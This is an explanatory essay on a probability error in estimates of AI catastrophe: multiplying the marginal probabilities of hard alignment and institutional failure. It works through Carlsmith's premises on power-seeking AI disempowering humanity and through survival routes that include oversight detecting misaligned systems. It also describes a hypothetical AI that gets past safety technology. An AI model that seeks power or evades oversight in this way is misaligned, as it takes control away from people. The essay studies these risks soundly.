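# Treating alignment difficulty and institutional failure as independent in estimates of AI catastrophe

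## What are the two probabilities, and what does multiplying them require?

Many estimates of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on an argument with two premises. The first is that alignment, the task of getting powerful AI systems to pursue what people intend, will turn out to be hard. The second is that the companies and governments responsible for dealing with that difficulty will fail to do so. If both premises are true, somebody deploys a powerful system with aims that nobody intended, and nobody stops it in time. The result is a catastrophe, which in this literature usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An estimator who accepts the argument assigns a probability to each premise and multiplies the two.

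Multiplying the two probabilities gives the right answer if the second is the probability that institutions fail *given that alignment is hard*. If the second is instead a general estimate of how likely institutions are to fail, the answer is wrong unless the two premises are statistically independent. With ordinary numbers, this substitution can make a 40% risk come out as 25%.

### The two premises

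Alignment is hard (H for short) when making powerful AI systems reliably pursue what people intend takes more effort or time than developers would put in by default. Difficulty comes in degrees, and H covers all those above this threshold. At the easy end, developers need only train away faults that show up in ordinary testing, which they would do anyway for commercial reasons. In harder cases, ordinary testing misses the faults, or fixing them takes years that a company racing its rivals does not expect to have. The good behaviour of present systems does not settle whether H is true. Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at the AI company Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but remains very worried about future ones.

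Institutional failure (F) means that companies, governments and international bodies neither prevent the deployment of dangerously misaligned AI systems nor pull them back afterwards. A system is dangerously misaligned if its aims depart dangerously from what people intend. The institutions include AI developers as well as regulators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also pools developers, governments and institutions into one "combined preventive capacity", though it lists failures of technical alignment and failures of governance as separate barriers.

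The closest published counterpart to this pair of premises comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) separates the "problem profile", meaning the technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, from the "competence profile", meaning the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid losing control of its AI systems. Competence includes caution within a single company, commitments between rivals that each can verify, limits on computing power and money, and government enforcement. Carlsmith describes the problem profile as "set by Nature". H is slightly different because it compares what alignment requires with what developers usually do.

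### One hundred futures

Counts are easier to reason with than percentages. Psychologists call counts of the form "a out of b" natural frequencies, and *How general is the natural frequency effect?* reports that they help people with probability problems that both laymen and physicians get wrong. This table therefore uses 100 imagined futures, all equally likely as far as the estimator can tell. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no source.

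| | Institutions fail (F) | Institutions do not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard (H) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Alignment is not hard | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A *marginal probability* is the probability of an event averaged over all the ways the world might be. It is named after the margins of tables like this one, where the totals are written. Alignment is hard in 50 of the 100 futures, so P(H) = 0.5. Institutions also fail in 50 futures, 40 from the top row and 10 from the second, so P(F) = 0.5 as well.

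A *joint probability* is the probability that two events both happen. Here it comes from a single cell, the 40 futures in which alignment is hard and institutions fail, so P(H and F) = 0.40. The two-premise argument is meant to estimate this probability.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of an event on the supposition that another is true. The probability of institutional failure on the supposition that alignment is hard is P(F|H), and the upright bar reads "given". To find it, throw out the 50 futures in which alignment is not hard and ask what share of the rest end in failure. The answer is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. The same procedure on the other row gives 10 out of 50, or 0.2. The marginal figure of 0.5 is the average of those two rates, with each row weighted by its share of the futures:

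P(F) = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5

It describes neither row. No estimator who knew whether alignment was hard would still say 0.5.

*Independence* means that learning that one event happened doesn't change the probability of the other. H and F are not independent in the table, since learning H raises the probability of F from 0.5 to 0.8. Learning F also raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.8, because alignment is hard in 40 of the 50 futures in which institutions fail. If H and F were independent with the same totals, each of the four inner cells would hold 25 futures.

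Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell which of these tables describes their situation, because totals of 50 and 50 are compatible with any number from 0 to 50 in the cell where both premises are true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of course notes on probability and decision, states that in general the separate probabilities of two propositions do not determine the probability that both are true.

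These probabilities are degrees of belief, since nobody can run the coming century 100 times and count the outcomes. Independence is therefore also a feature of someone's beliefs, according to the same notes, and two propositions can be independent for one person but not for another. Alignment difficulty and institutional failure are dependent for an estimator if learning about one would change what they expect of the other, whether or not hard alignment would cause institutions to fail.

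The supposition in P(F|H) also has to be indicative rather than subjunctive. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the difference with *Hamlet*. If Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, somebody else did, because the play exists and must have an author. If Shakespeare *had not written* it, probably nobody would have. In the first case, which is indicative, we add the supposed fact to everything we already know and adjust the rest to fit. In the second, which is subjunctive, we imagine the fact changed and drop whatever followed from it. For P(F|H), the estimator imagines *discovering* that alignment is hard, in the actual world with its actual companies and governments, and asks what they would then expect from those institutions.

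### The chain rule, and where the error enters

The rule for the probability that both premises are true is the chain rule:

P(H and F) = P(H) × P(F|H)

P(F|H) is the share of hard futures in which institutions fail, so multiplying it by P(H) gives the probability that both are true. In the table, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Textbooks often define P(F|H) as P(H and F) divided by P(H). According to Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, some philosophers object to that definition and hold that conditional probability is the more basic notion. Their view suits risk estimation, where nobody starts with the joint probability. The estimator judges P(F|H) directly, by thinking about a world in which alignment is hard, and then multiplies it by P(H) to get the joint probability.

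The chain rule can equally start from the institutions, as P(F) × P(H|F), and 0.5 × 0.8 is again 0.40. So the marginal probability of institutional failure does have a place in a correct calculation, provided that the other factor is the probability that alignment is hard *given* that institutions fail. The error is to multiply two marginals:

P(H) × P(F) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This product of marginals uses P(F) where it should use P(F|H). That amounts to assuming that institutions fail in half of the 50 futures in which alignment is hard, because they fail in half of all futures. In the table they fail in four-fifths of those 50, so the calculation gives 25 catastrophic futures instead of 40. Under independence, P(F) and P(F|H) are equal and the substitution makes no difference, which is why introductory courses can teach students to multiply the chances of two coins both landing heads without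 mentioning conditions. If institutions did better when alignment was hard, the substitution would overstate the risk.

Carlsmith gives the correct rule in two forms. The 2025 essay multiplies the probability of facing each problem profile by the probability of avoiding failure on that profile "conditional on facing it", across all the profiles that might turn out to be the real one. The two-premise argument is a coarser version that sorts the profiles into hard and not hard and keeps only the hard ones. (Even a correctly calculated product omits the 10 futures in which institutions fail although alignment is not hard, because they are outside the conjunction of H and F.) Carlsmith's earlier and longer argument, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has six premises. The third covers the difficulty of alignment, and the fourth and fifth cover society's failure to prevent or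 contain the damage. Each premise after the first is followed by a vertical bar and the numbers of the premises before it, so readers who substitute their own probabilities can see what each one is conditional on.

The best-known case of the error is the trial of Sally Clark, whom a British court convicted in 1999 of murdering her two infant sons. She attributed their deaths to sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that about 1 infant in 8,500 dies this way, and squared the figure to get 1 in 73 million for two in one family. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called the approach "statistically invalid". Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* reported the Society's view that squaring would be right only if cot deaths arose independently within families, and that anyone assuming so would have to justify it with evidence. Brothers share genes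 and a home, so a first cot death is a reason to think a second more likely. An appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003.

The mathematics magazine Plus started from a different figure for a first cot death, 1 in 1,303, and put the chance of a second in the same family at roughly 1 in 100, which gives about 1 in 130,000 for both. Squaring 1 in 1,303 would have given about 1 in 1.7 million, so using the conditional probability for the second death makes the result about thirteen times higher. Meadow's figure could also be checked against reported cases. With some 650,000 births a year in England and Wales, it implied one double cot death a century, but a charity in the field was hearing of one or two a year. People who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe have no such record to check their result against.

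### Why the slip is easy

The question "How likely are institutions to fail?" sounds complete, and most people have an opinion ready. They base it on a general impression of governments and companies, which may have little to do with alignment.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how much confidence US adults have in their government "to regulate use of AI effectively". The question sets no condition about how hard the job will be. In February 2026, 67% had not too much confidence or none, up from 62% in 2024. The share lacking confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, and fell from 70% to 61% on the Republican side. Between the two surveys, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. That change could easily move the two parties' supporters in opposite directions, and it is hard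 to think of any news about the difficulty of alignment that would. The 67% is a share of respondents, not a probability of failure, so it should not go into a risk estimate as it stands. But an estimator who relies on a general impression of government is using the same sort of material.

Such an estimator may be right about institutions, since 0.5 is the correct value of P(F) in the table. The mistake is using 0.5 in a product that requires 0.8.

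Splitting the work between specialists makes this more likely. Suppose a team gets P(H) from machine-learning researchers and P(F) from experts on regulation. Even if both groups answer carefully, the regulation experts will consider how institutions perform across the whole range of futures, including those in which institutions have little to cope with, unless someone asks them to assume that alignment has turned out to be hard.

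The phrase "fail to cope" doesn't specify what institutions must cope with. Someone who takes it to mean coping with a hard alignment problem is estimating P(F|H), and is right to multiply it by P(H). Someone who takes it to mean coping with AI in general is estimating P(F). Both may write "institutions fail to cope" beside their number, and the difference won't show in the calculation, because 0.25 looks as plausible as 0.40.

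## How large is the error, and which way does it run?

Multiplying the marginals in the table of 100 futures gave 0.25, where the right answer was 0.40. With other beliefs about alignment and institutions, the error can be proportionally much larger, close to zero, or in the opposite direction. Its size and direction depend on P(H) and on the rates at which institutions fail when alignment is hard and when it is not.

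### The gap between the two answers

By the chain rule, the true joint probability is P(H) × P(F|H). Subtracting the product of marginals from it leaves

P(H and F) − P(H)P(F) = P(H) × [P(F|H) − P(F)]

P(F) is the weighted average of the two failure rates:

P(F) = P(H) × P(F|H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(F|not H)

Subtract that average from P(F|H), and the terms rearrange to

P(F|H) − P(F) = (1 − P(H)) × [P(F|H) − P(F|not H)]

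Putting this back into the first line gives the full expression for the gap:

P(H and F) − P(H)P(F) = P(H) × (1 − P(H)) × [P(F|H) − P(F|not H)]

For the table of 100 futures, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15, the difference between 0.40 and 0.25.

The product of the first two factors, P(H) and 1 − P(H), measures how unsure the estimator is about whether alignment is hard. It is largest, at 0.25, when P(H) is 0.5, and falls to zero when P(H) is 0 or 1. Someone who is sure that alignment is hard can use P(F) without error, because they are averaging only over futures in which alignment is hard.

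The bracket is the probability that institutions fail if alignment is hard, minus the probability that they fail if it is not. If the two probabilities are equal, the bracket is zero and the premises are independent. If institutions are more likely to fail when alignment is hard, the bracket is positive and the shortcut understates the risk. The bracket is at most 1 in absolute value, and the factor multiplying it is at most 1/4, so the shortcut is never off by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

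Risk analysts sometimes express the same gap as a correlation. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, describe the method. Score each future 1 if the first event happens and 0 if it doesn't, do the same for the second event, and correlate the two columns of scores. This amounts to dividing the gap by

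√[P(H)(1 − P(H)) × P(F)(1 − P(F))]

In the table of 100 futures, the correlation is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. If we know the probability of each of two yes-or-no events, their correlation determines the exact probability that both happen. A correlation between quantities such as height and income leaves much more about their relationship open.

Even a weak positive correlation can raise a joint probability substantially. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, two events have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, so their joint probability would be 0.0638 if they were independent. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 0.101, an increase of more than half. The proportional increase is larger for rarer events. If the probabilities are about 5% and 1%, the same correlation makes the joint probability roughly ten times what it would be under independence.

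### Why the error is worst for people who think alignment is probably easy

An error of five percentage points means little to someone whose estimate is 70% and a great deal to someone whose estimate is 3%. To see the error in proportion, divide the true answer by the mistaken one. P(H) appears in both and cancels:

P(H)P(F|H) / P(H)P(F) = P(F|H) / P(F)

Hard alignment raises the chance of institutional failure above its average, and the true risk exceeds the estimate that assumes independence by the same factor.

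The next table varies only P(H). It keeps the failure rates from the 100 futures, 0.8 when alignment is hard and 0.2 when it is not. All its numbers are illustrative.

| P(H) | P(F) | Product of marginals | True joint probability | Gap | True ÷ mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.206 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.08 | 0.054 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
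| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.666 | 0.72 | 0.054 | 1.1 |

The shortcut underestimates the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points whether the probability of hard alignment is 0.1 or 0.9. At 0.9 it gives 67% instead of 72%, a difference few people would act on. At 0.1 it gives 2.6% instead of 8%, about a third of the correct figure. The proportional error is largest for people who think hard alignment is unlikely. At 0.1, they expect alignment not to be hard in 90 of 100 futures, so their general opinion of institutions is mostly about how institutions handle a manageable problem. They then apply that opinion to the ten futures where the problem is not manageable.

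The shortcut can understate the risk by a factor of at most 1/P(H). Failures in hard futures are part of all failures, so P(F) is at least P(H) × P(F|H). The true answer is at most 1.11 times the mistaken one when P(H) is 0.9, twice when it is 0.5, and ten times when it is 0.1.

The shortcut also exaggerates disagreement. Two people might agree on both failure rates and differ only in P(H), which one puts at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. The correct calculation gives risks of 8% and 72%, a ninefold difference. Multiplying marginals gives 2.6% and 66.6%, which differ by a factor of about 26. Multiplying marginals counts their disagreement about alignment twice, in P(H) and again in P(F), because the person who thinks alignment is more likely to be hard also expects more institutional failure overall.

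All of this assumes that each person's P(F) is the average of their own two rates. An estimator might instead take P(F) = 0.5 from a panel of regulation experts and keep their own P(F|H) at 0.8. The ratio is then 1.6, regardless of how likely they think it is that alignment is hard.

Forecasts of human extinction from AI show how widely such ratios can vary. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and then for the same probability supposing some earlier event happens. Dividing the second answer by the first gives a ratio of the same form as P(F|H)/P(F), with extinction in place of institutional failure. Some respondents were superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25%.

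One of the earlier events was a general decline of institutions, meaning a steep fall in US charitable giving, a steep rise in corruption in the US or Europe, or a steep rise in autocracy worldwide. The superforecasters' average ratio for this event was 1.0. The average ratio was 23 for another event, in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and experts then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. Only seven people answered that question, and one strong opinion accounts for much of the average, so 23 is a poor guide to what forecasters in general believe. Still, both events could loosely be called institutional failures, and multiplying marginal probabilities would have been harmless for the first but badly wrong for the second.

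The most extreme example comes from one superforecaster, who gave a 0.5% probability that by 2030 AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from voting, moving freely, or using their money or the internet. The same forecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% overall, but at 10% if that event happened. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities gives a 5 in a million chance of both. The chain rule, which uses the 10% instead, gives 5 in 10,000, a hundred times more. The AI-risk experts in the same study put extinction at 17% on average. Starting from 17%, the ratio of conditional to unconditional probability can't be more than about 6, because the conditional probability would exceed 100%. The experts' average ratio for this event was 1.9, compared with 13.4 for the superforecasters.

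### When the shortcut overstates the risk

The bracket in the gap formula is negative if institutions fail less often when alignment is hard. An estimator might believe this on the grounds that a visibly hard problem would prompt governments to act. Suppose, as an illustration, that P(F|H) is 0.3, P(F|not H) is 0.6 and P(H) is 0.5. The average failure rate is then

P(F) = (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45

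and the product of marginals is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The true joint probability is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The shortcut now overstates the risk by half, because it charges the hard futures with failures that mostly happen in the easy ones.

Here too the proportional error is larger for people who think alignment is unlikely to be hard. With the same two failure rates and P(H) at 0.1, the product is 0.057 when the true value is 0.03, so the estimate is nearly twice too high. With P(H) at 0.9, the product is 0.297 and the true value is 0.27, an overestimate of 10%.

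The 1/P(H) limit applies only to understatement. With P(H) at 0.5, the shortcut can understate the risk by at most a factor of two, but it can overstate it by much more. If institutions rarely failed when alignment was hard, so that P(F|H) was 0.03 and the other numbers stayed the same, the true joint probability would be 0.015 and the product about 0.16. An estimator who has no view on whether the dependence is positive or negative therefore can't assume that the product is too low or too high.

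### What the marginals allow on their own

Suppose somebody reports only that P(H) is 0.4 and P(F) is 0.5. Out of 100 futures, alignment is hard in 40 and institutions fail in 50. Both happen in at most 40 futures, if institutions fail in every future where alignment is hard. They might never happen together, since 40 and 50 add up to only 90. The joint probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the product, 0.2, is just the midpoint of that range.

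The general rule is that P(H and F) lies between

max(0, P(H) + P(F) − 1) and min(P(H), P(F))

where "max" picks the larger of the two numbers in its brackets and "min" the smaller. The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than either happens at all. The lower limit rises above zero only when the marginals add up to more than 1, because then some overlap is unavoidable. George Boole knew at least part of this rule in 1854, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without information about dependence.

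These limits are proportionally narrow for pessimists and wide for most other people. Marginals of 0.9 and 0.74, from the last row of the table, confine the joint probability to between 0.64 and 0.74, so someone who holds them will be roughly right however they combine the two. Marginals of 0.1 and 0.26 allow anything from 0 to 0.1. Adding premises usually widens the range. If an argument has six premises, each with a marginal of 0.8, their product is 0.26, but the probability that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

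Knowing the sign of the dependence narrows the range of possible joint probabilities. In the example with 0.4 and 0.5, the range is 0.2 to 0.4 if the dependence is positive and 0 to 0.2 if it is negative. The product of the marginals is 0.2, the bottom of the first range and the top of the second. So someone who believes that hard alignment makes institutional failure more likely, but still multiplies the marginals, reports the lowest risk consistent with that belief.

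Ferson and colleagues think risk analysts should begin with these limits and narrow them only as evidence about dependence comes in. Analysts usually assume independence instead, and drop the assumption only when they have to. "Wishing variables were independent so the analysis is easier doesn't make them so," they write. In their example, a pressure tank ruptures if certain combinations of its relays and switches fail. If all the parts fail independently, the probability of a rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the tank is used. With no assumption about dependence, it could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000, so assuming independence may understate the risk by up to a factor of four. But knowing how some of the parts are related can narrow the range almost to a single value, very close to 3.5.

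Analysts still assume independence despite the advice against it. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, describes it as a very common assumption that "rarely receives scrutiny", even in probability bound analysis, a method for cases in which the data are too thin to support exact probabilities.

A range of 0 to 0.4 is accurate but of little use to anyone making a decision about AI risk. Asking the estimator for P(F|H), the probability that institutions fail given that alignment is hard, replaces the range with a single number. It also allows a check on whether the estimator's answers are consistent with one another.

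### Testing a set of answers

An estimator who has given P(H), P(F) and P(F|H) is committed to a fourth number, whether or not they have thought about it. Rearranging the formula for the average failure rate gives

P(F|not H) = [P(F) − P(H) × P(F|H)] / (1 − P(H))

If P(H) = 0.4, P(F) = 0.5 and P(F|H) = 0.8, again as illustrative values, then institutions fail in 50 out of 100 futures. Of those failures, 32 happen in the 40 futures where alignment is hard. That leaves 18 failures among the other 60 futures, so P(F|not H) is 0.30. The estimator can now ask whether they believe institutions would fail in three out of ten futures where alignment was not hard.

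If the estimator expects institutions to fail in three in ten of the futures where alignment is not hard, the estimates are consistent and the joint probability is 0.32, compared with 0.20 from multiplying the marginals. If they think one in ten is closer, P(F) = 0.5 conflicts with their other estimates, even if it seemed reasonable by itself. To keep P(H) and P(F|H), they must lower P(F) to 0.38. They can't keep P(F) = 0.5 by raising P(F|H) instead, because even if institutions failed in all 40 of the hard futures, they would fail in only 46 of the 100 futures overall.

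Some combinations of estimates are inconsistent. For example, if the probability that alignment is hard, P(H), is 0.4, and P(F|H), the probability that institutions fail given that it is hard, is 0.9, then the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The overall probability that institutions fail, P(F), includes every case where both happen, so it can't be 0.3. With that value, the formula for P(F|not H) would also give an impossible result, −0.1.

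Philosophers and statisticians call such beliefs incoherent, and traditionally show the problem with a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The estimator should consider 36 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if alignment is hard and institutions fail, and 30 cents fair for one that pays $1 if institutions fail. A bookmaker sells the estimator the first ticket and buys the second from them, leaving the estimator down 6 cents. If alignment is hard and institutions fail, the estimator collects $1 and pays out $1, so the loss stays at 6 cents. It also stays at 6 cents if institutions don't fail, because neither ticket pays. If institutions fail but alignment is not hard, the estimator pays out $1 and collects nothing, for a total loss of $1.06.

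Coherence usually allows a wide range of values for a further estimate. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (2020) states that if a person's existing answers are coherent, the values they can coherently give to one further question form an unbroken interval, a general result that extends a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. With P(H) at 0.4 and P(F|H) at 0.8, for example, P(F) can be anything from 0.32 to 0.92. An estimator would therefore miss most mistaken values of P(F) unless they also checked the P(F|not H) those values imply.

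McCaslin and colleagues built a check of this kind into their survey. If a forecaster's answers implied that extinction together with the earlier event was more likely than extinction by any route, the survey prompted them to revise, and the researchers followed up on any answers that stayed incoherent. In a later exercise, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for 16 scenarios and for extinction in each one, and saw what overall probability of extinction their answers implied. Two of the seven gave overall estimates about four times as high as in the main survey several months earlier, one rising from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that the exercise or events in the meantime might explain this. If it was the exercise, thinking about particular futures led these two forecasters to raise their general estimates.

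Passing a coherence test doesn't make an estimate accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten such tests to forecasts by language models, including the chain rule and the formula for the average. Models that did well on some of the tests also tended to forecast well, and the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 for consistency of conditional probabilities. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not make them more accurate.

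An estimate that just multiplies the two marginal probabilities passes all of these tests, because it is coherent to believe that institutions fail equally often whether or not alignment is hard. A conflict can appear only if the estimator judges P(F|H), the probability of institutional failure given that alignment is hard, separately and before seeing the value the product assumed.

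## Do published estimates condition one premise on the other?

Three published estimates that multiply a series of steps all specify conditional probabilities, so none of them explicitly treats alignment difficulty and institutional failure as independent. The error can still occur less obviously if an estimator labels a number conditional but bases it on the world as it is today, or if a later writer repeats the premises without the conditions. To check whether an estimate of institutional failure assumes that alignment is hard, a reader has to look at the separate premises and the reasons for each number.

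### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over people. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and make plans that account for what power over humans would let them do. The last column below shows the running product of Carlsmith's figures through each row.

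| | Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
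| 5 | This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In a note from May 2022, Carlsmith raises it to more than 10% but gives no new figures for the separate premises, so it is unclear whether the increase reflects more worry about alignment, about institutions, or about how soon such systems would arrive.

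Premise 3 covers the difficulty of alignment, and society's failure to respond falls mostly under premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to fail visibly before any system does a trillion dollars of damage, so premise 4 requires that people saw those failures and didn't respond adequately. Premise 5 is that the world would still fail to recover control after that much damage. Multiplying the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 gives 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%, the closest figure in the report to P(F|H). The match is rough. For example, Carlsmith doubts premise 4 partly because misaligned systems might have limited abilities or plan only a short way ahead, which could prevent the damage without any response from institutions.

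Carlsmith's reasons suggest that these numbers really are conditional. Carlsmith writes that the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 are true, because developers are then probably building systems that are misaligned but tempting to deploy. Carlsmith also considers the difficulty of alignment when discussing whether society would correct its mistakes. If safe methods cost more or make systems less capable, cautious developers fall behind careless ones, and failures can keep getting worse even when everyone can see them.

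A change in Carlsmith's numbers is also evidence that he conditions his estimates. An appendix restates the argument in three premises, leaving out the one about strong incentives, and the probability that alignment is hard drops from 40% to 35%. Carlsmith explains that without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. If he had ignored the conditions, he would have had no reason to change the 40%. With an 80% chance of strong incentives and a 40% chance that alignment is hard given those incentives, an overall figure of 35% implies a 15% chance that alignment is hard without them.

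Suppose a reader replaced the 26% with their overall probability that humanity will lose control to misaligned AI. That probability would also include futures in which premise 3 is false. If the chance of losing control were 5% in those futures, the average would be (0.4 × 0.26) + (0.6 × 0.05) = 13.4%, and the final estimate would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%.

Premise 3 is also partly about institutions. Whether a misaligned system looks attractive to deploy depends on regulation, liability and the threat of a public backlash, all of which Carlsmith mentions when defending the 40%. If premise 3 is true, these pressures haven't been strong enough to deter developers, which is a reason to expect less of institutions in premises 4 and 5, even before considering how hard the technical problem is.

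### A ban first, alignment second

Carlsmith's appendix also turns the argument round and asks, at each step, how likely humanity is to be safe if nothing earlier has saved it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, build their whole estimate this way. They describe four routes to survival:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
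2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. The probability that they all fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability for several imaginary forecasters. Each entry before the last column is the chance that a route succeeds if the routes to its left have failed.

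| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the failure chances multiply to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. These results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. They don't endorse any one row, but they think the strong optimist is unreasonable and the risk is at least 5%.

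Institutions matter at two steps here, the ban and oversight, which relies on regulations and human operators as well as on technology. The ban comes before alignment, whereas Carlsmith puts the difficulty of alignment before society's response. A forecaster estimating the probability of a ban doesn't yet know whether alignment is hard, so the estimate has to average over both possibilities. On its own, that estimate looks like the marginal probability of institutional failure.

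It does no harm if the next number corrects for it. The third column is the chance that alignment succeeds *given that there was no ban*, and the absence of a ban is evidence about alignment. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban might come about in three ways, one of which is that accidents frighten governments into acting. Accidents are probably more common if alignment is hard, so if the research was never banned, that may be because little went wrong.

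As an illustration, we can imagine 100 futures in which extremely powerful AI is technically possible, and treat "alignment is hard" and "alignment fails" as the same thing.

| | Ban | No ban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Alignment is not hard | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

If a forecaster starts with the ban, the chance of no ban is 0.75, and alignment is hard in 30 of those 75 futures, or 0.40, so the chance of both is 0.30. If the forecaster starts with alignment, the chance that it is hard is 0.50, and the chance of no ban when it is hard is 0.60, which also gives 0.30. Either order works as long as every number after the first is conditional on everything before it. A forecaster who put the ban first but kept 0.50 for hard alignment would get 0.375, which is too high because alignment is hard in only 0.40 of the futures without a ban.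 In a table where bans were rarer when alignment was hard, the same mistake would make the answer too low.

A forecaster can also condition too much. Someone trying to avoid marginals might multiply the chance of no ban given hard alignment, 0.60, by the chance of hard alignment given no ban, 0.40. Both are conditional probabilities, but their product, 0.24, corresponds to nothing in the table. The forecaster has to start with the probability of one event, estimated without conditioning on the other.

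Putting alignment first is probably easier because it follows the order of cause and effect. People can picture a world with a hard technical problem and ask what its governments would do. In the other order, they have to reason from an effect back to one of its causes, from "there was no ban" to "so alignment is probably easier than I thought." Cappelen and colleagues don't spell out this inference for their third column, though their instructions require it.

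Their comparison with coins may even discourage conditioning. In it, humanity's fate rests on up to four coins, each with its own bias, and the next is tossed only if the last one landed tails. But earlier tosses don't change a coin's bias, so its chance of tails is the same whether or not it is conditioned on the earlier coins landing tails. Elsewhere they imagine a castaway who might be rescued by either of two boat companies, and ask how likely the second is to send a boat if the first doesn't. This fits the problem better, because a storm that kept the first boat in port would probably keep the second there too.

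The last two routes also share obstacles. Cappelen and colleagues say early on that the challenges to each route are structurally independent, but later acknowledge that conflict between AI systems and people would make AI harder both to align and to oversee. The 0.5 that the moderate optimist gives to oversight must therefore be the chance of overseeing systems that have already turned out misaligned. If that forecaster had been thinking of AI systems in general, and the right figure for misaligned ones was 0.25 (again an illustration), the overall risk would be 9.4% instead of 6.25%. Sienicki and Sienicki, who don't estimate a probability of extinction, similarly warn that modelling prevention and recovery separately doesn't make their causes independent, because the same institutions may be responsible for both.

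The order of the columns also doesn't have to match the order of events. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Oversight is the last of the four routes, but here its early success prevents the second route, a ban, from happening. A forecaster who takes the scenario seriously should remember, when judging oversight, that in some worlds without a ban, oversight had been working well for years.

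### How the conditions drop out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's six premises with a short name for each, and notes in a footnote that the restated premises are unconditional, "whereas Carlsmith conditionalizes each premise on the previous premises". This difference does not weaken the paper's argument, because Thorstad is examining whether AI systems with many different goals would seek power on a catastrophic scale, and does not assign probabilities to the premises or multiply them.

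A reader who finds the list there and starts filling in probabilities is more likely to miss that they should be conditional, because the premises are worded without conditions and the footnote is easy to miss. Carlsmith's own abstract lists the six premises in almost the same words and also leaves out the conditions.

The wording of the premises is also a problem. The fourth premise on Thorstad's list is that "some such misaligned systems" will seek power, and the fifth is that "this problem" will scale up. Read as an unconditional prediction, the fifth premise seems to mean that misaligned systems will exist, seek power *and* disempower humanity. Its probability then already includes the earlier steps, so multiplying it by their probabilities counts those steps again.

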